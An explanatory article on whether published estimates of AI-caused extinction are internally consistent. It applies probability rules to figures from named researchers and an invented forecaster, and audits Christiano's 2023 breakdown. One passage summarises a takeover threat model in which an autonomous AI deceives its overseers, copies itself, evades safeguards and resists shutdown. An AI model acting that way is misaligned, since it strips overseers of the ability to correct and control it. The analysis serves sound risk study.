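# Internal consistency of AI catastrophe estimates across takeoff, misuse and misalignment scenarios

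## What does an AI catastrophe estimate claim, and when do two estimates conflict?

An AI catastrophe estimate is the probability that a person or group assigns to artificial intelligence causing a disaster on the scale of human extinction. People in the field often call it p(doom), short for "probability of doom". A headline estimate is one overall probability that covers every way things could go wrong. A scenario estimate gives the chance of one particular future, such as a sudden jump in AI abilities, or the chance of catastrophe if that future arrives. A set of estimates is consistent (technically, "coherent") when a person can hold all of them without breaking the rules of probability. Many people publish both headline and scenario estimates, and the two are not always consistent. For example, someone who puts extinction from AI at 5% overall, and extinction from one type of AI accident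 at 10% over the same period, has made a mistake somewhere, whatever the real risk is.

AI researchers exchanged such estimates for years before most people heard of them. The mathematician Klainerman (2026) recounts in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that hundreds of them signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The estimates reached a mass audience in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and was leaving its rival Anthropic, accused both companies of gambling with human lives, in a post that drew more than 170 million views within days. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed Coxon and gave his own estimate of the chance that AI kills all humans: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (quoted in Shendruk, 2026, *Stop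 trusting the extinction math*).

The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters story from the end of that month, reports a video in which Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more. Klainerman, who thinks the fears are exaggerated, cites two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, gave roughly 50%, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. In October, the former DeepMind researcher Alex Turner told a summit that the risk of AI killing humanity within ten years was one in three, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026).

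### Event, horizon, condition and judge

Those five figures range from 10% to 70%, but they don't all estimate the same thing. To compare them, a reader has to know what event each person had in mind, when it would have to happen by (the horizon), what the person assumed (the condition), and whose judgement the number represents.

| Person | Probability | Event | Horizon | Condition | Where the figure comes from |
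|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | more than 10% | AI kills all humans | ten years | none stated | own post, quoted by Shendruk |
| Nanda | at least 10% | human extinction | none reported | none reported | video, reported by The Jerusalem Post |
| Irving | about 50% | human extinction | none given | none reported | interview, cited by Klainerman |
| Williams | 70% | human extinction | three years | no regulation or coordinated slowdown | press report, cited by Klainerman |
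| Turner | one in three | AI kills humanity | ten years | none reported | event recording, reported by EconoTimes |

All five refer to extinction. Many other people who give a p(doom) mean something broader, and some include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society, as Scribner (2026) points out in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes where most people survive. But Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) repeats his phrase in a discussion of extinction odds, and Shendruk defines p(doom) as the probability of extinction and lists Amodei under that heading at 10–25%.

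One person's estimate can vary widely depending on which event it covers. AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims* records the views of an anonymous computer science professor on the alignment team of a major AI lab. This researcher gives a 25% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and an 85% chance that humanity will be permanently disempowered by then, meaning that it loses control of its future for good, whether or not people survive.

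Time horizons are easily misreported. A few lines after quoting Hubinger's "within the next decade", Shendruk restates it as a greater than 10% chance "by 2030". A decade from September 2026 ends in 2036, the year that Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*, used for Coxon's warning that same week. The 2030 date may come from Coxon, who wrote of "the end of the decade" in a post that Fortune (2026) quotes. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would be a little over 1% a year, or between 4% and 5% by the end of 2030. A 10% chance by the end of 2030 would grow to about 22% over the full ten years. Few forecasters think the risk is that even, since most tie it to the arrival of particular AI systems, but shortening the horizon still makes the claim stronger.

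An estimate with no stated time horizon, such as Irving's 50%, could cover the next ten years or the whole future. Irving could therefore also give, for example, a 15% estimate for the next decade without contradiction.

A condition narrows the set of futures that an estimate covers. Hubinger's sentence has no condition, so it is most naturally read as covering every future, including those in which governments step in. Williams's 70% leaves those futures out. So does the view of the computer scientist David Krueger, who told Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, that extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments worldwide change course. Reporters sometimes add conditions. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, summarized Hubinger as giving a 10% chance "without proper safeguards", words that do not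 appear in the statement as Shendruk quotes it. The same summary changed "more than 10%" to "10%", which turned a lower bound into a point estimate. Turner's one in three is consistent with Hubinger's wording but not with Maxwell's.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in September 2026, gave several estimates of AI risk that November, with different time horizons and conditions. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports the estimate with the shortest horizon. Takeover means that AI systems which do not share human values come to govern the world. *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a risk close to 50% over three years if AI labs take no proactive steps. A steady 10% a year would give a three-year risk of 27%. The difference must come from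 risk that rises after the first year, or from the condition, which excludes futures where the labs act. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Christiano on "something like a coin flip" if developers build AI as fast as they can. The article's opening line applies those odds to "the next year or so" and omits the condition about speed, which the quoted words do not support.

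Hubinger's post uses "we" for the belief that AI could kill all humans and "I" for the estimate that the chance is above 10%, so the number is one employee's and not Anthropic's. Endorsing a number is also weaker than offering one. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, called a 10% risk of extinction "a not unreasonable estimate", which commits him to very little. Some figures reach readers through intermediaries. Klainerman writes that Williams "reportedly" gave the 70%, and cites a cryptocurrency news site for it. The Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) put the three-year warning and the call for regulation in a Malayalam headline, but no percentage. The indirect sourcing alone means the 70% deserves more caution than Hubinger's figure.

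### Takeoff and the two routes

Three terms come up in almost every scenario estimate. The first is takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. Forecasters usually call a takeoff "fast" if it lasts between a few months and about a year, though definitions vary. Christiano (2026) describes the usual mechanism, a feedback loop, in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. Once AI systems can do all the work of AI research, any improvement in training or algorithms yields more and better automated researchers, who can then find the next improvement. Christiano thinks full automation could easily be anywhere from several months to several years away, which is a forecast of when the loop might start, not of how fast AI would improve afterwards. Klainerman doubts that such a loop can sustain itself, because existing systems improve particular components under human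 direction. Estimates include takeoff as a condition rather than as a catastrophe in itself, because a fast one would leave people less time to notice and correct mistakes.

The misalignment route is catastrophe caused by AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend. Nobody has to want the outcome, and Turner stressed that nobody would have to instruct an AI to bring it about. In the version Axios outlines, a highly autonomous system deceives its overseers, copies itself, evades safeguards and resists attempts to shut it down. The result could be a takeover, which could but need not end in extinction. Christiano expects a permanent loss of control if developers build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) without better alignment, but says only that "most people could die" in that case.

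In the misuse route, people deliberately use AI to do harm or to seize power. Axios lists devastating cyberattacks, the crippling of critical infrastructure and help with designing biological weapons. The AI may do exactly what its users ask, in which case the fault lies in their request. The two routes are harder to separate in a story about the future than in theory. For example, Scribner describes a rogue AI that develops biological weapons "for nefarious actors", which involves both routes.

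### Four rules of probability

A few rules determine whether two estimates are consistent. The figures in the examples are invented unless they are attributed by name.

**An outcome cannot be more likely than a broader outcome that includes it.** If A cannot happen without B, then P(A) ≤ P(B). For example, the chance that misaligned AI kills everyone by 2036 cannot exceed the chance that AI of any kind kills everyone by 2036.

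Christiano's November figures can be checked for consistency. Besides the 10% for a takeover within a year, Wilkins quotes "maybe 20 percent" for misalignment disrupting ordinary life within a year, because people are dead or enslaved or suffer collateral damage. If a takeover would disrupt ordinary life, it can't be more likely than such disruption, so the two estimates are consistent. They would conflict if the takeover estimate were 20% and the disruption estimate 10%.

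**The chain rule** gives the probability that two things both happen:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

The conditional probability P(B | A) is the chance of B if A happens. If the chance of a fast takeoff is 40%, and the chance of catastrophe given a fast takeoff is 25%, then the chance of a fast takeoff that leads to catastrophe is 0.40 × 0.25 = 10%. The probability of a longer chain is also a product, with each step conditional on all the steps before it. Christiano's warning describes such a chain, from superintelligence without better alignment to loss of control to mass death. The common error is to multiply by the unconditional probability of a later step. Loss of control may be unlikely in general but very likely once somebody has built a superintelligence that nobody knows how to align.

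**The law of total probability** builds a headline estimate out of scenarios. For a catastrophe C and a fast takeoff F:

P(C) = P(F) × P(C | F) + P(not F) × P(C | not F)

Suppose the same person, who gives a 40% chance of a fast takeoff and a 25% chance of catastrophe if it happens, gives a 5% chance of catastrophe otherwise. Their headline estimate must then be 0.40 × 0.25 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 13%. The headline estimate is a weighted average of the conditional estimates, so it always lies between them. Most checks on published estimates rely on this.

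This is also how to turn a conditional figure like Williams's into a headline. Someone might accept the 70%, believe that regulation or a slowdown is as likely as not, and expect either one to cut the three-year risk to 10%. Their headline would be 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 40%. Someone else who accepts the same 70% but is nearly sure that governments will act would have a much lower headline.

**The addition rule** covers events that can overlap:

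P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

If the chance of a catastrophe involving misalignment is 8%, the chance of one involving misuse is 6%, and the chance of one involving both is 2%, then the chance of a catastrophe by either route is 8 + 6 − 2 = 12%. Without the subtraction, cases that involve both would count twice. In a survey by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, which Scribner charts, experts put the likelihood of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030, under business as usual, at 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 21% for cyberattacks and weapons. A weapon built with a dangerously capable AI could fall under both headings, so adding the two figures to get 42.5% could count some cases twice.

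### Contradiction, disagreement and accuracy

Two estimates contradict each other when one person holds both at the same time and no single set of probabilities could include both. Hubinger and Irving are different people, so they can disagree but not contradict each other in this sense, and the size of their disagreement is unclear because Irving's figure has no time horizon. A person can also change an estimate over time without being inconsistent. Semafor, for example, describes Christiano as a longstanding believer in a relatively gradual takeoff who now sees a meaningful risk in the very near term.

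Whether one person's estimates contradict each other often depends on how the outcomes are defined. The researcher discussed earlier gave 25% for extinction and 85% for permanent disempowerment, both by 2100. "Disempowerment" ordinarily includes extinction, since dead people control nothing. On that definition the estimates are consistent, because the 25% is part of the 85% and the remaining 60% covers futures in which people survive but no longer have control. If the word meant only that people survive without control, the estimates would contradict each other, because the two outcomes would be mutually exclusive and their probabilities would add up to 110%.

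Other statements are too loose to test. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said on *The Daily Show* that there was a 70% chance of "all humans dead or something similarly bad" and, when asked to clarify, answered "extinction", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Could Make Humans Obsolete, Pose Extinction Risk, Say Ex-OpenAI Researcher*. Taken literally, the two answers give extinction alone the same 70% as the wider event, which leaves no probability for "something similarly bad". Kokotajlo was probably speaking casually, and a critic would have to establish which event he meant before calling the answers inconsistent.

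The classic argument against holding inconsistent probabilities is the Dutch book argument, which treats a probability as the price at which a person would either buy or sell a bet. Imagine a ticket that pays $100 if misaligned AI causes a disaster that kills a million people by 2036, and another that pays $100 if AI causes such a disaster in any way at all. Someone who thinks the first has a 10% chance of paying out and the second a 5% chance should be willing to buy the first for $10 and sell the second for $5. They lose $5 if there is no disaster, and also if misaligned AI causes one, because the two payouts cancel. If the cause is misuse alone, they lose $105. They lose money in every possible future, and could have known this beforehand. Bets on extinction itself are useless in practice, because nobody would be left to collect, and a cautious person can always decline to bet. The argument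 still shows that the two estimates are flawed, because no state of the world could make both prices fair.

Consistent estimates can still be inaccurate. One forecaster might put extinction from AI this century at 0.1% and another at 90%, each with scenario estimates that add up exactly, but at most one of them can be close to the truth. Consistent figures can even be plain guesses, as Hinton and Shendruk consider all such numbers to be. If a set of estimates is inconsistent, at least one figure has to change, but the rules of probability don't determine which.

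## How do you check a headline figure against its parts?

Five steps, taken in order, show whether a headline estimate is consistent with the scenario estimates behind it:

1. Check that every figure refers to the same event, horizon and condition.
2. Decide how the parts fit together. They can form a chain, a partition or an overlapping list.
3. Calculate the total that the parts imply, or the range of possible totals if a figure is missing.
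4. Compare the result with the headline estimate.
5. If the two conflict, find the smallest change that would remove the conflict.

The steps apply to one person's figures, because a group's medians can break the rules of probability even when each member's answers are consistent.

Ruth, an invented forecaster, gives a 10% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects) by 2100. She defines a fast takeoff as one that takes less than a year. She gives a 30% chance that one happens by 2100, and a 40% chance of catastrophe by 2100 if it does.

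Ruth's three figures contradict each other. The chance of a fast takeoff that leads to catastrophe is 0.30 × 0.40 = 12%, which is more than her 10% estimate for catastrophes of every kind. Any risk from slower takeoffs would only add to the 12%. With a real forecaster, most of the work is in the first two steps, which establish whether the multiplication applies.

### Matching event, horizon and condition

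*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers of advanced AI, points out that there is no standard method for calculating p(doom). Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn against directly combining estimates that rest on different conditions, time horizons or definitions of the outcome. That is right for exact calculations, but such differences don't always rule out a comparison, because it is often clear which figure should be larger.

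If Ruth's 10% covers only extinction, while her 40% covers any existential catastrophe, the conflict disappears, because some of the 12% can consist of futures in which people survive without control over their lives, which her headline excludes. If instead the 40% covers only extinction and the 10% covers any existential catastrophe, the conflict remains, and matching the definitions could only make it worse. The same reasoning applies to time horizons. A 10% headline for catastrophe by 2050 is compatible with a 12% fast branch for catastrophe by 2100, but the figures conflict if the dates are swapped.

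A headline figure can be compared directly with its parts only if they all assume the same conditions. Perhaps Ruth's 30% and 40% both assume that governments never regulate AI, while her headline 10% does not. The 12% then applies only to futures without regulation. If she thinks there is a 50% chance of such a future, fast takeoff without regulation contributes 6 percentage points to her headline, which leaves 4 points for everything else.

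In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters (people with top records in forecasting tournaments) about the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They advise future interviewers to insist on an unconditional figure as the baseline and to refuse conditional answers, such as the common one that starts "If we do nothing from this point on". They defined extinction as a fall in the world's population below 5,000, with AI as a proximate cause. Someone who accepts that definition should give the death of every last human the same probability or a lower one.

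### Chain, partition or overlapping list

A chain is a series of steps that must all happen for the catastrophe to occur. A partition is a set of scenarios of which exactly one will happen. An overlapping list contains routes to catastrophe that can occur together. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an example of a chain from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who treats existential risk from power-seeking AI as six conditions that must all hold. Its example of a list comes from Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, who describes several conditions, any of which could bring about a catastrophe. The total risk in a chain can't exceed the probability of its least likely step. For a list, the total is at least the probability of the most likely route. Many arguments combine the two, so that catastrophe follows if A and B both hold, or if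 C does.

The wording of a forecast often leaves unclear how its items fit together. If the catastrophe couldn't happen without a particular item, that item is a step in a chain. If no two items could occur in the same future, and one of them has to happen, they form a partition.

Ruth's 30% and 40% are a two-step chain inside one branch of a partition. The other branch covers every future without a fast takeoff by 2100, which includes slow takeoffs and also futures with no takeoff at all, which are easy to forget. If Ruth had published "30% fast, 70% slow", she would probably have meant the speed of takeoff given that one happens. Suppose she also thinks a takeoff by 2100 is only 80% likely. The chance of a fast takeoff is then 0.80 × 0.30 = 24%, and the fast branch contributes 0.24 × 0.40 = 9.6%, which is just low enough to be consistent with her 10% headline.

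Sienicki and Sienicki divide the future differently, according to whether AI first causes a civilization-scale disaster. Their total is the probability of an existential outcome with such a disaster plus the probability of one without it. They insist on keeping the second term unless the forecaster explicitly sets it to zero, because people could gradually lose control of their future without any disaster, through a series of sensible delegations. Likewise, Ruth's 12% covers only the fast-takeoff branch, so it is a minimum for her headline figure and equals it only if she thinks there is no risk without a fast takeoff.

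### The total, and what happens when a figure is missing

Ruth gives no figure for the risk of catastrophe without a fast takeoff, so the risk in that 70% of futures could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The implied total is therefore between 12% and 12 + 70 = 82%, and her 10% is below that range. If she had put the risk without a fast takeoff at 5%, the implied total would be a single figure, 0.12 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 15.5%.

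McCaslin and colleagues built the lower limit into their survey. They asked each respondent for P(U), the probability of extinction by 2100, and then about a series of possible warning signs. One of these would count as having occurred if, for example, AI systems kept at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election by 2030. For each warning sign c, the respondent gave P(c) and P(U | c), and the survey software checked that

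P(U) > P(U | c) × P(c)

If the answers failed the condition, the software asked the respondent to revise them, and the researchers followed up on any that were still incoherent at the end. The condition is very slightly too strict, because someone can consistently think that extinction can only happen if c happens, which makes the two sides equal.

Published forecasts usually have gaps. Suppose Ruth publishes only her 30% for a fast takeoff (F) and her 10% for catastrophe (C). Her estimate of the risk given a fast takeoff is then unknown, but it still has a limit, because a fast takeoff that ends in catastrophe can't be more likely than catastrophe:

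P(F) × P(C | F) ≤ P(C)

0.30 × P(C | F) ≤ 0.10

P(C | F) ≤ 1/3

The lower limit depends on how much the two events must overlap. Probabilities of 30% and 10% add up to less than 100%, so the events need not overlap, and P(C | F) can be anywhere from 0 to one third. If Ruth's headline were 80%, the two probabilities would add up to 110%, so the events would have to overlap by at least 10 percentage points, and P(C | F) would be at least 0.10 / 0.30, or one third.

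Each possible value also fixes the risk without a fast takeoff, because the weighted average has to come to 10%:

| Catastrophe given fast takeoff | Catastrophe otherwise |
|---|---|
| 0% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 5.7% |
| 30% | 1.4% |
| 33.3% | 0% |

The top row describes someone who thinks a fast takeoff makes people safe, which is an unusual view. Anyone who thinks fast takeoffs are more dangerous must be in a row below the second, where the risk given a fast takeoff is between 10% and 33.3%. If Ruth also said in an interview that a fast takeoff would double the risk, her figures must be about 15.4% with a fast takeoff and 7.7% without one.

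If the probability of a scenario is missing, the other figures can still put an upper limit on it. With a 10% headline and a 40% risk given a fast takeoff, the chance of a fast takeoff is at most 0.10 / 0.40 = 25%. McCaslin and colleagues asked interviewees for the probability of extinction, P(U), and its probability given an event, P(U | c), but not for the probability of the event, P(c), and later wrote that they should have. They had, however, told interviewees to choose events that were at least 10% likely, which allows a partial check on the first event each person chose. Learning that this event had happened could raise the person's estimate of extinction at most tenfold, so someone who started at 2% could go no higher than 20%.

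The limit is tightest for people with very low headline figures. In an example from McCaslin and colleagues, a person who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million can assign at most a one-in-a-thousand chance to ever learning something that would raise the estimate to 0.1%. A sceptic who says both "one in a million" and "I'd be at 1% if an AI ever copied itself out of a lab" must therefore think the chance of such an escape is at most one in 10,000.

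### Routes that overlap

Suppose Ruth also estimates the risk by cause, and gives 8% for a catastrophe that involves misaligned AI and 5% for one that involves deliberate misuse. Her total for the two routes should then be between 8% and 13%. It is 8% if every misuse catastrophe also involves misalignment, because the 5% is then part of the 8%, and 13% if no catastrophe involves both. In general, the total for a list of routes lies between the largest single figure and the sum of them all, or 100% if the sum is higher than that.

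If the two routes were independent, meaning that one occurring would not change the probability of the other, they would overlap in 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.4% of futures and the total would be 12.6%. Independence is a claim about the world, though people often treat it as the neutral assumption, and it could be wrong in either direction. Both routes need very capable AI, so a future with one is more likely than average to contain the other, which lowers the total below 12.6%. But a catastrophe by one route may leave no opportunity for the other, which raises the total towards 13%.

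Ruth's 10% headline is inside the range, so it doesn't contradict her figures for the two routes. But it implies an overlap of 8 + 5 − 10 = 3%, which means three fifths of her misuse catastrophes must also involve misalignment. If she pictures misuse as a terrorist group with an obedient AI, she will probably not accept this, and she will have to change one of the three figures even though they are consistent.

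The upper limit of 13% also depends on the list being complete. If Ruth thinks AI could cause a catastrophe without misalignment or misuse, such as a war that two countries' automated defences start by accident, her headline figure could be higher than 13%, but it still couldn't be lower than 8%.

Asking for the probability of each combination of routes removes the guesswork, because exactly one combination must occur. On the figures above, Ruth would have to give 5% for misalignment alone, 2% for misuse alone, 3% for both together and 90% for no catastrophe. McCaslin and colleagues did this with four of their warning signs. They asked their superforecasters for the probability of each of the 16 yes-or-no combinations, and for the chance of extinction in each case. They considered the task too laborious for the experts. Every extra item doubles the number of combinations, so ten routes would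 need 1,024 answers.

### How large a gap matters, and what would close it

Ruth's fast branch exceeds her headline by only two percentage points, and rounding might explain that. If she rounds everything to the nearest 5%, her 30% could be as low as 27.5% and her 40% as low as 37.5%, which multiply to 10.3%. Her 10% could be as high as 12.5%, so there may be no conflict. If she rounds to the nearest whole percent, the smallest possible product is 0.295 × 0.395 = 11.7% and the largest possible headline is 10.5%, so the figures do conflict.

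In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested AI models as forecasters against ten consistency rules, including the chain rule and the law of total probability. They scored each mismatch by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's probabilities. They tolerated small scores because a forecaster who says 48% one day and 50% the next can still be useful. Their threshold was 0.01, roughly the score a model would get for giving the Republican and Democratic candidates a combined 110% chance of winning a US presidential election.

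On that measure Ruth's three figures score about 0.001, so they would pass easily. The measure is stricter near 0% and 100%. A headline of 0.1% with a branch of 2.1% has the same two-point gap, but it scores about 0.013 and fails. That seems right, because that branch is 21 times as large as its headline, while Ruth's is only a fifth larger. Because a strict contradiction can be minor, a fair critic reports the size of the gap along with the verdict.

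Any of Ruth's three figures could change to close the gap. The smallest sufficient change depends on how much risk she sees without a fast takeoff:

| Figure that changes | No risk without a fast takeoff | 5% risk without a fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Headline (10%) | up to 12% | up to 15.5% |
| Chance of a fast takeoff (30%) | down to 25% | down to about 14% |
| Catastrophe given a fast takeoff (40%) | down to 33.3% | down to about 22% |

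The middle column gives the smallest change to each figure that would, on its own, satisfy the rules. In percentage points, the headline changes least, by two points, compared with five for the chance of a fast takeoff and nearly seven for the risk given one. In relative terms, the headline changes most, because it rises by a fifth while either of the others would fall by a sixth. Which repair is smallest therefore depends on the measure, and a critic who says that Ruth "really" believes 12% has chosen for her which figure to change. All three repairs also commit her to zero risk in the 70% of futures without a fast takeoff. Hardly anyone believes that, and a risk of even 5% in those futures would require much larger changes.

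### Six common errors

Suppose Ruth adopts the 5% and raises her headline figure to 15.5%. By her estimates, 300 out of 1,000 possible futures have a fast takeoff, and 120 of those end in catastrophe. Of the other 700, 35 end in catastrophe. The total is 155 catastrophes in 1,000 futures, or 15.5%.

People often estimate the chance of a catastrophe by multiplying unconditional probabilities for each step. Say Ruth thinks there is a 50% chance that someone builds superintelligence by 2100, a 20% chance that someone builds it and loses control of it, and a 10% chance that someone builds it, loses control and causes an existential catastrophe. Multiplying the three gives 1%, which counts her doubt about superintelligence three times. The right answer is 10%, because the last figure already includes the earlier steps. Multiplying conditional probabilities also gives 10%, with 50% for building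 superintelligence, 40% for losing control of it once built, and 50% for catastrophe once control is lost. Multiplying unconditional probabilities can also make the result too high if the early steps make the later ones less likely, for instance because a frightening near miss leads governments to act.

People also easily confuse P(catastrophe | fast takeoff) with P(fast takeoff | catastrophe). In Ruth's case the first is 120 out of 300, or 40%, and the second is 120 out of 155, or about 77%. She could truthfully say that most catastrophes in her estimate begin with a fast takeoff. A listener who took this to mean that most fast takeoffs end in catastrophe would nearly double her estimate of the danger of a fast takeoff. If the listener then multiplied the 77% by her 30%, the fast branch would come out at 23% instead of 12%, and her 15.5% headline would wrongly seem contradictory.

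Mixing time horizons causes some of the largest errors. A risk of 10% per decade becomes about 54% by 2100 only if the yearly risk stays constant. With about 7.4 decades left and a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe in each, the chance of avoiding it throughout is 0.9 to the power of 7.4, or about 46%. Adding 10% for each decade would give 74%, which is wrong even when the risk is constant. But if someone gives 10% for the coming decade and expects the risk to halve every decade, their total by 2100 is about 19%. If they think all the danger lies in the arrival of superintelligence, and that this will be over within ten years, their total is still 10%.

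In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) sets out the mathematics for converting a monthly risk into a probability over a longer period. The hazard at any time is the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Hazards add up over time to a cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe over the whole period is 1 − e^(−H). A constant hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, giving a probability of about 11%. The formula also works when the hazard changes, but a forecaster then has to know how it changes to calculate H for a longer period.

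Gan gives two reasons to expect the hazard to change over time. First, in the model, more capable AI is more dangerous, so the hazard rises as the technology advances unless safety research reduces it. Second, Gan separates the risk of having a powerful model in use, which builds up month by month, from the risk of moving to a more powerful one, which depends on how far capabilities advance and not on how long the advance takes. Gan's scenario uses a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that there is a 75% chance of catastrophe during an 18-month takeoff at full speed. Spreading that risk evenly would give a hazard of nearly 8% a month, which would be too high for the first months and too low for the last. It would also be a poor guide to the years after the takeoff, when the risk from further advances might have stopped.

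Adding the probabilities of overlapping routes or outcomes counts some futures more than once. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilization and the permanent loss of human influence over the future, which they note can coincide. If a forecaster gives them 6%, 5% and 9%, the sum is 20%. But extinction also ends human influence, and a collapse might too, so the true total could be as low as 9%. Multiplying the chances of avoiding each outcome gives 0.94 × 0.95 × 0.91 = 81%, or a total risk of about 19%, but this is valid only if the three outcomes are independent, an assumption Sienicki and Sienicki specifically warn against.

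The opposite mistake is to treat mutually exclusive scenarios as independent. Suppose Ruth divides her 70% into a 50% chance of a slow takeoff and a 20% chance of no takeoff by 2100. The chance of some kind of takeoff is then 30 + 50 = 80%. Treating fast and slow takeoffs as independent would give 1 − 0.70 × 0.50 = 65%. This is 15 points too low because it allows a 0.30 × 0.50 = 15% chance of a takeoff that is both fast and slow, which is impossible.

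Finally, people average conditional risks without weighting them. Ruth's risks are 40% with a fast takeoff and 5% without one. The plain average, 22.5%, would be her headline figure only if the two branches were equally likely. With weights of 30% and 70%, the answer is 15.5%. A plain average also depends on how the forecaster divides up the future. If Ruth split fast takeoffs into those that take less than a month and those that take longer, and kept the risk at 40% for both, her beliefs and the weighted average would stay the same, but the plain average of her three figures would rise to 28.3%.

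## Do the breakdowns that individuals publish add up?

Most of the breakdowns in this section add up if the figures are rounded generously. None contains an outright contradiction, but several add up only under an assumption the forecaster didn't state, and some pairs of estimates that readers often multiply together cover different time periods.

### Christiano's list of 2023

Three years before joining OpenAI's board, Christiano published a list of probabilities because people who asked about "a really bad outcome from AI" kept meaning different things. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model* reproduces it. "Powerful AI" in the list means AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and the estimates allow for whatever people will do to prevent a disaster. Unlike Carlsmith's chain of six conditions, the list consists mostly of sums:

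| Total | Parts | What keeps the parts from overlapping |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover: 22% | 15% that AI built by humans takes over; 7% that it doesn't, but builds smarter AI that eventually does | The wording of the second part |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI: 20% | 11% because of a takeover; 9% for other reasons, such as a more destructive war | Each mass death has one main cause |
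| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI: 46% | 22% takeover; 9% deaths for other reasons; 15% other ways, such as a permanent dystopia | An assumption that no future has both a takeover and a mass death from another cause |

The arithmetic is right in all three rows, but adding the parts is valid only if they can't occur together. This holds for the first row, whose second part explicitly excludes the first. It nearly holds for the second, though a war in which an AI seizes power halfway through would be hard to assign to one part.

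The third row adds up only if the 22% and the 9% don't overlap. If a war kills most people and AI then takes over what is left, that future counts toward both the 22% for takeover and the 9% for mass death from other causes. If the two events were independent, they would overlap in 0.22 × 0.09 = 2% of futures, and the total would be 44%. Christiano calls the 9% "additional" in the third row, which suggests that he meant only futures without a takeover. But the second row uses the same 9% for every mass death that a takeover didn't cause. Both uses are correct only if none of those deaths occur in a future that also contains a takeover.

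The event also changes between the rows. The 9% is the chance that most humans die in the second row, but Christiano labels it "extinction" in the third. When a reader asked what "dying" meant, he said he had meant more than half of all people, and had implicitly assumed that for causes other than takeover this was about as likely as extinction. He called that imprecise. Survivors of a war that killed 60% of humanity might rebuild. If such wars made up a third of the 9%, the 46% would fall to 43%.

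More than half of Christiano's 46% headline estimate (46 − 20 = 26 percentage points) comes from futures in which most people are still alive ten years after powerful AI, provided that the "other ways" involve no mass deaths. This fits his reply to a commenter that the world seems reasonably robust against extinction but not against takeover and similar failures. Quoting the 46% as the chance that most people die more than doubles his estimate of 20%.

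### The horizon of the 11%

The list implies at least a 50% chance that most humans die if AI takes over, but it doesn't give an exact figure. Dividing the 11% for deaths from a takeover by the 22% for a takeover gives 50%. However, a reader who had drawn a diagram of the list pointed out that the 11% is part of a total that stops ten years after powerful AI, so it leaves out takeovers that kill most people later. If those had a probability of 3%, the reader's example, the chance would be 14 / 22 = 64%. The line giving the 11% doesn't mention the ten-year limit, and another reader asked whether it applied.

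Readers also asked whether the 7% for a takeover "further down the line" was limited to ten years. Christiano replied that almost all of his takeover probability falls within ten years of powerful AI, and that his views weren't precise enough to draw the distinction. The 22% can therefore fit within the ten-year total of 46%. The 11% still has a gap, because a takeover in the ninth year might not kill most people until the fifteenth.

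The list also doesn't show which takeovers are the deadly ones. The 11% could come entirely from takeovers by AI that humans build, or it could include all of the later takeovers (7%) and only 4% from AI that humans build. Anyone who draws the list as a flow from one event to the next has to guess such numbers, and *Graphical Representations* warns that one of its diagrams, by Michael Trazzi, probably contains guesses of this kind.

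### What "0.5 significant figures" leaves of the audit

Christiano told readers to treat his numbers as having "0.5 significant figures". He might put the same belief at 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. The two-percentage-point overlap between war and takeover is too small to count as an error when his estimates can move by 17 points.

The exact match between the 46% and the sum of its parts is also weak evidence of consistency, because Christiano appears to have calculated the total by adding the parts. A harder test would be to ask him for the total alone, on another day, and see whether his answer was close to 46%.

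Some checks still work on estimates this imprecise. A takeover is one way of irreversibly damaging the future, so it can't be more likely than irreversible damage overall. That order would hold even if the estimate for overall damage fell to 33% and the estimate for takeover rose by a third, to 29%. But the two-point gap between takeover (22%) and most humans dying (20%) is too small to be meaningful.

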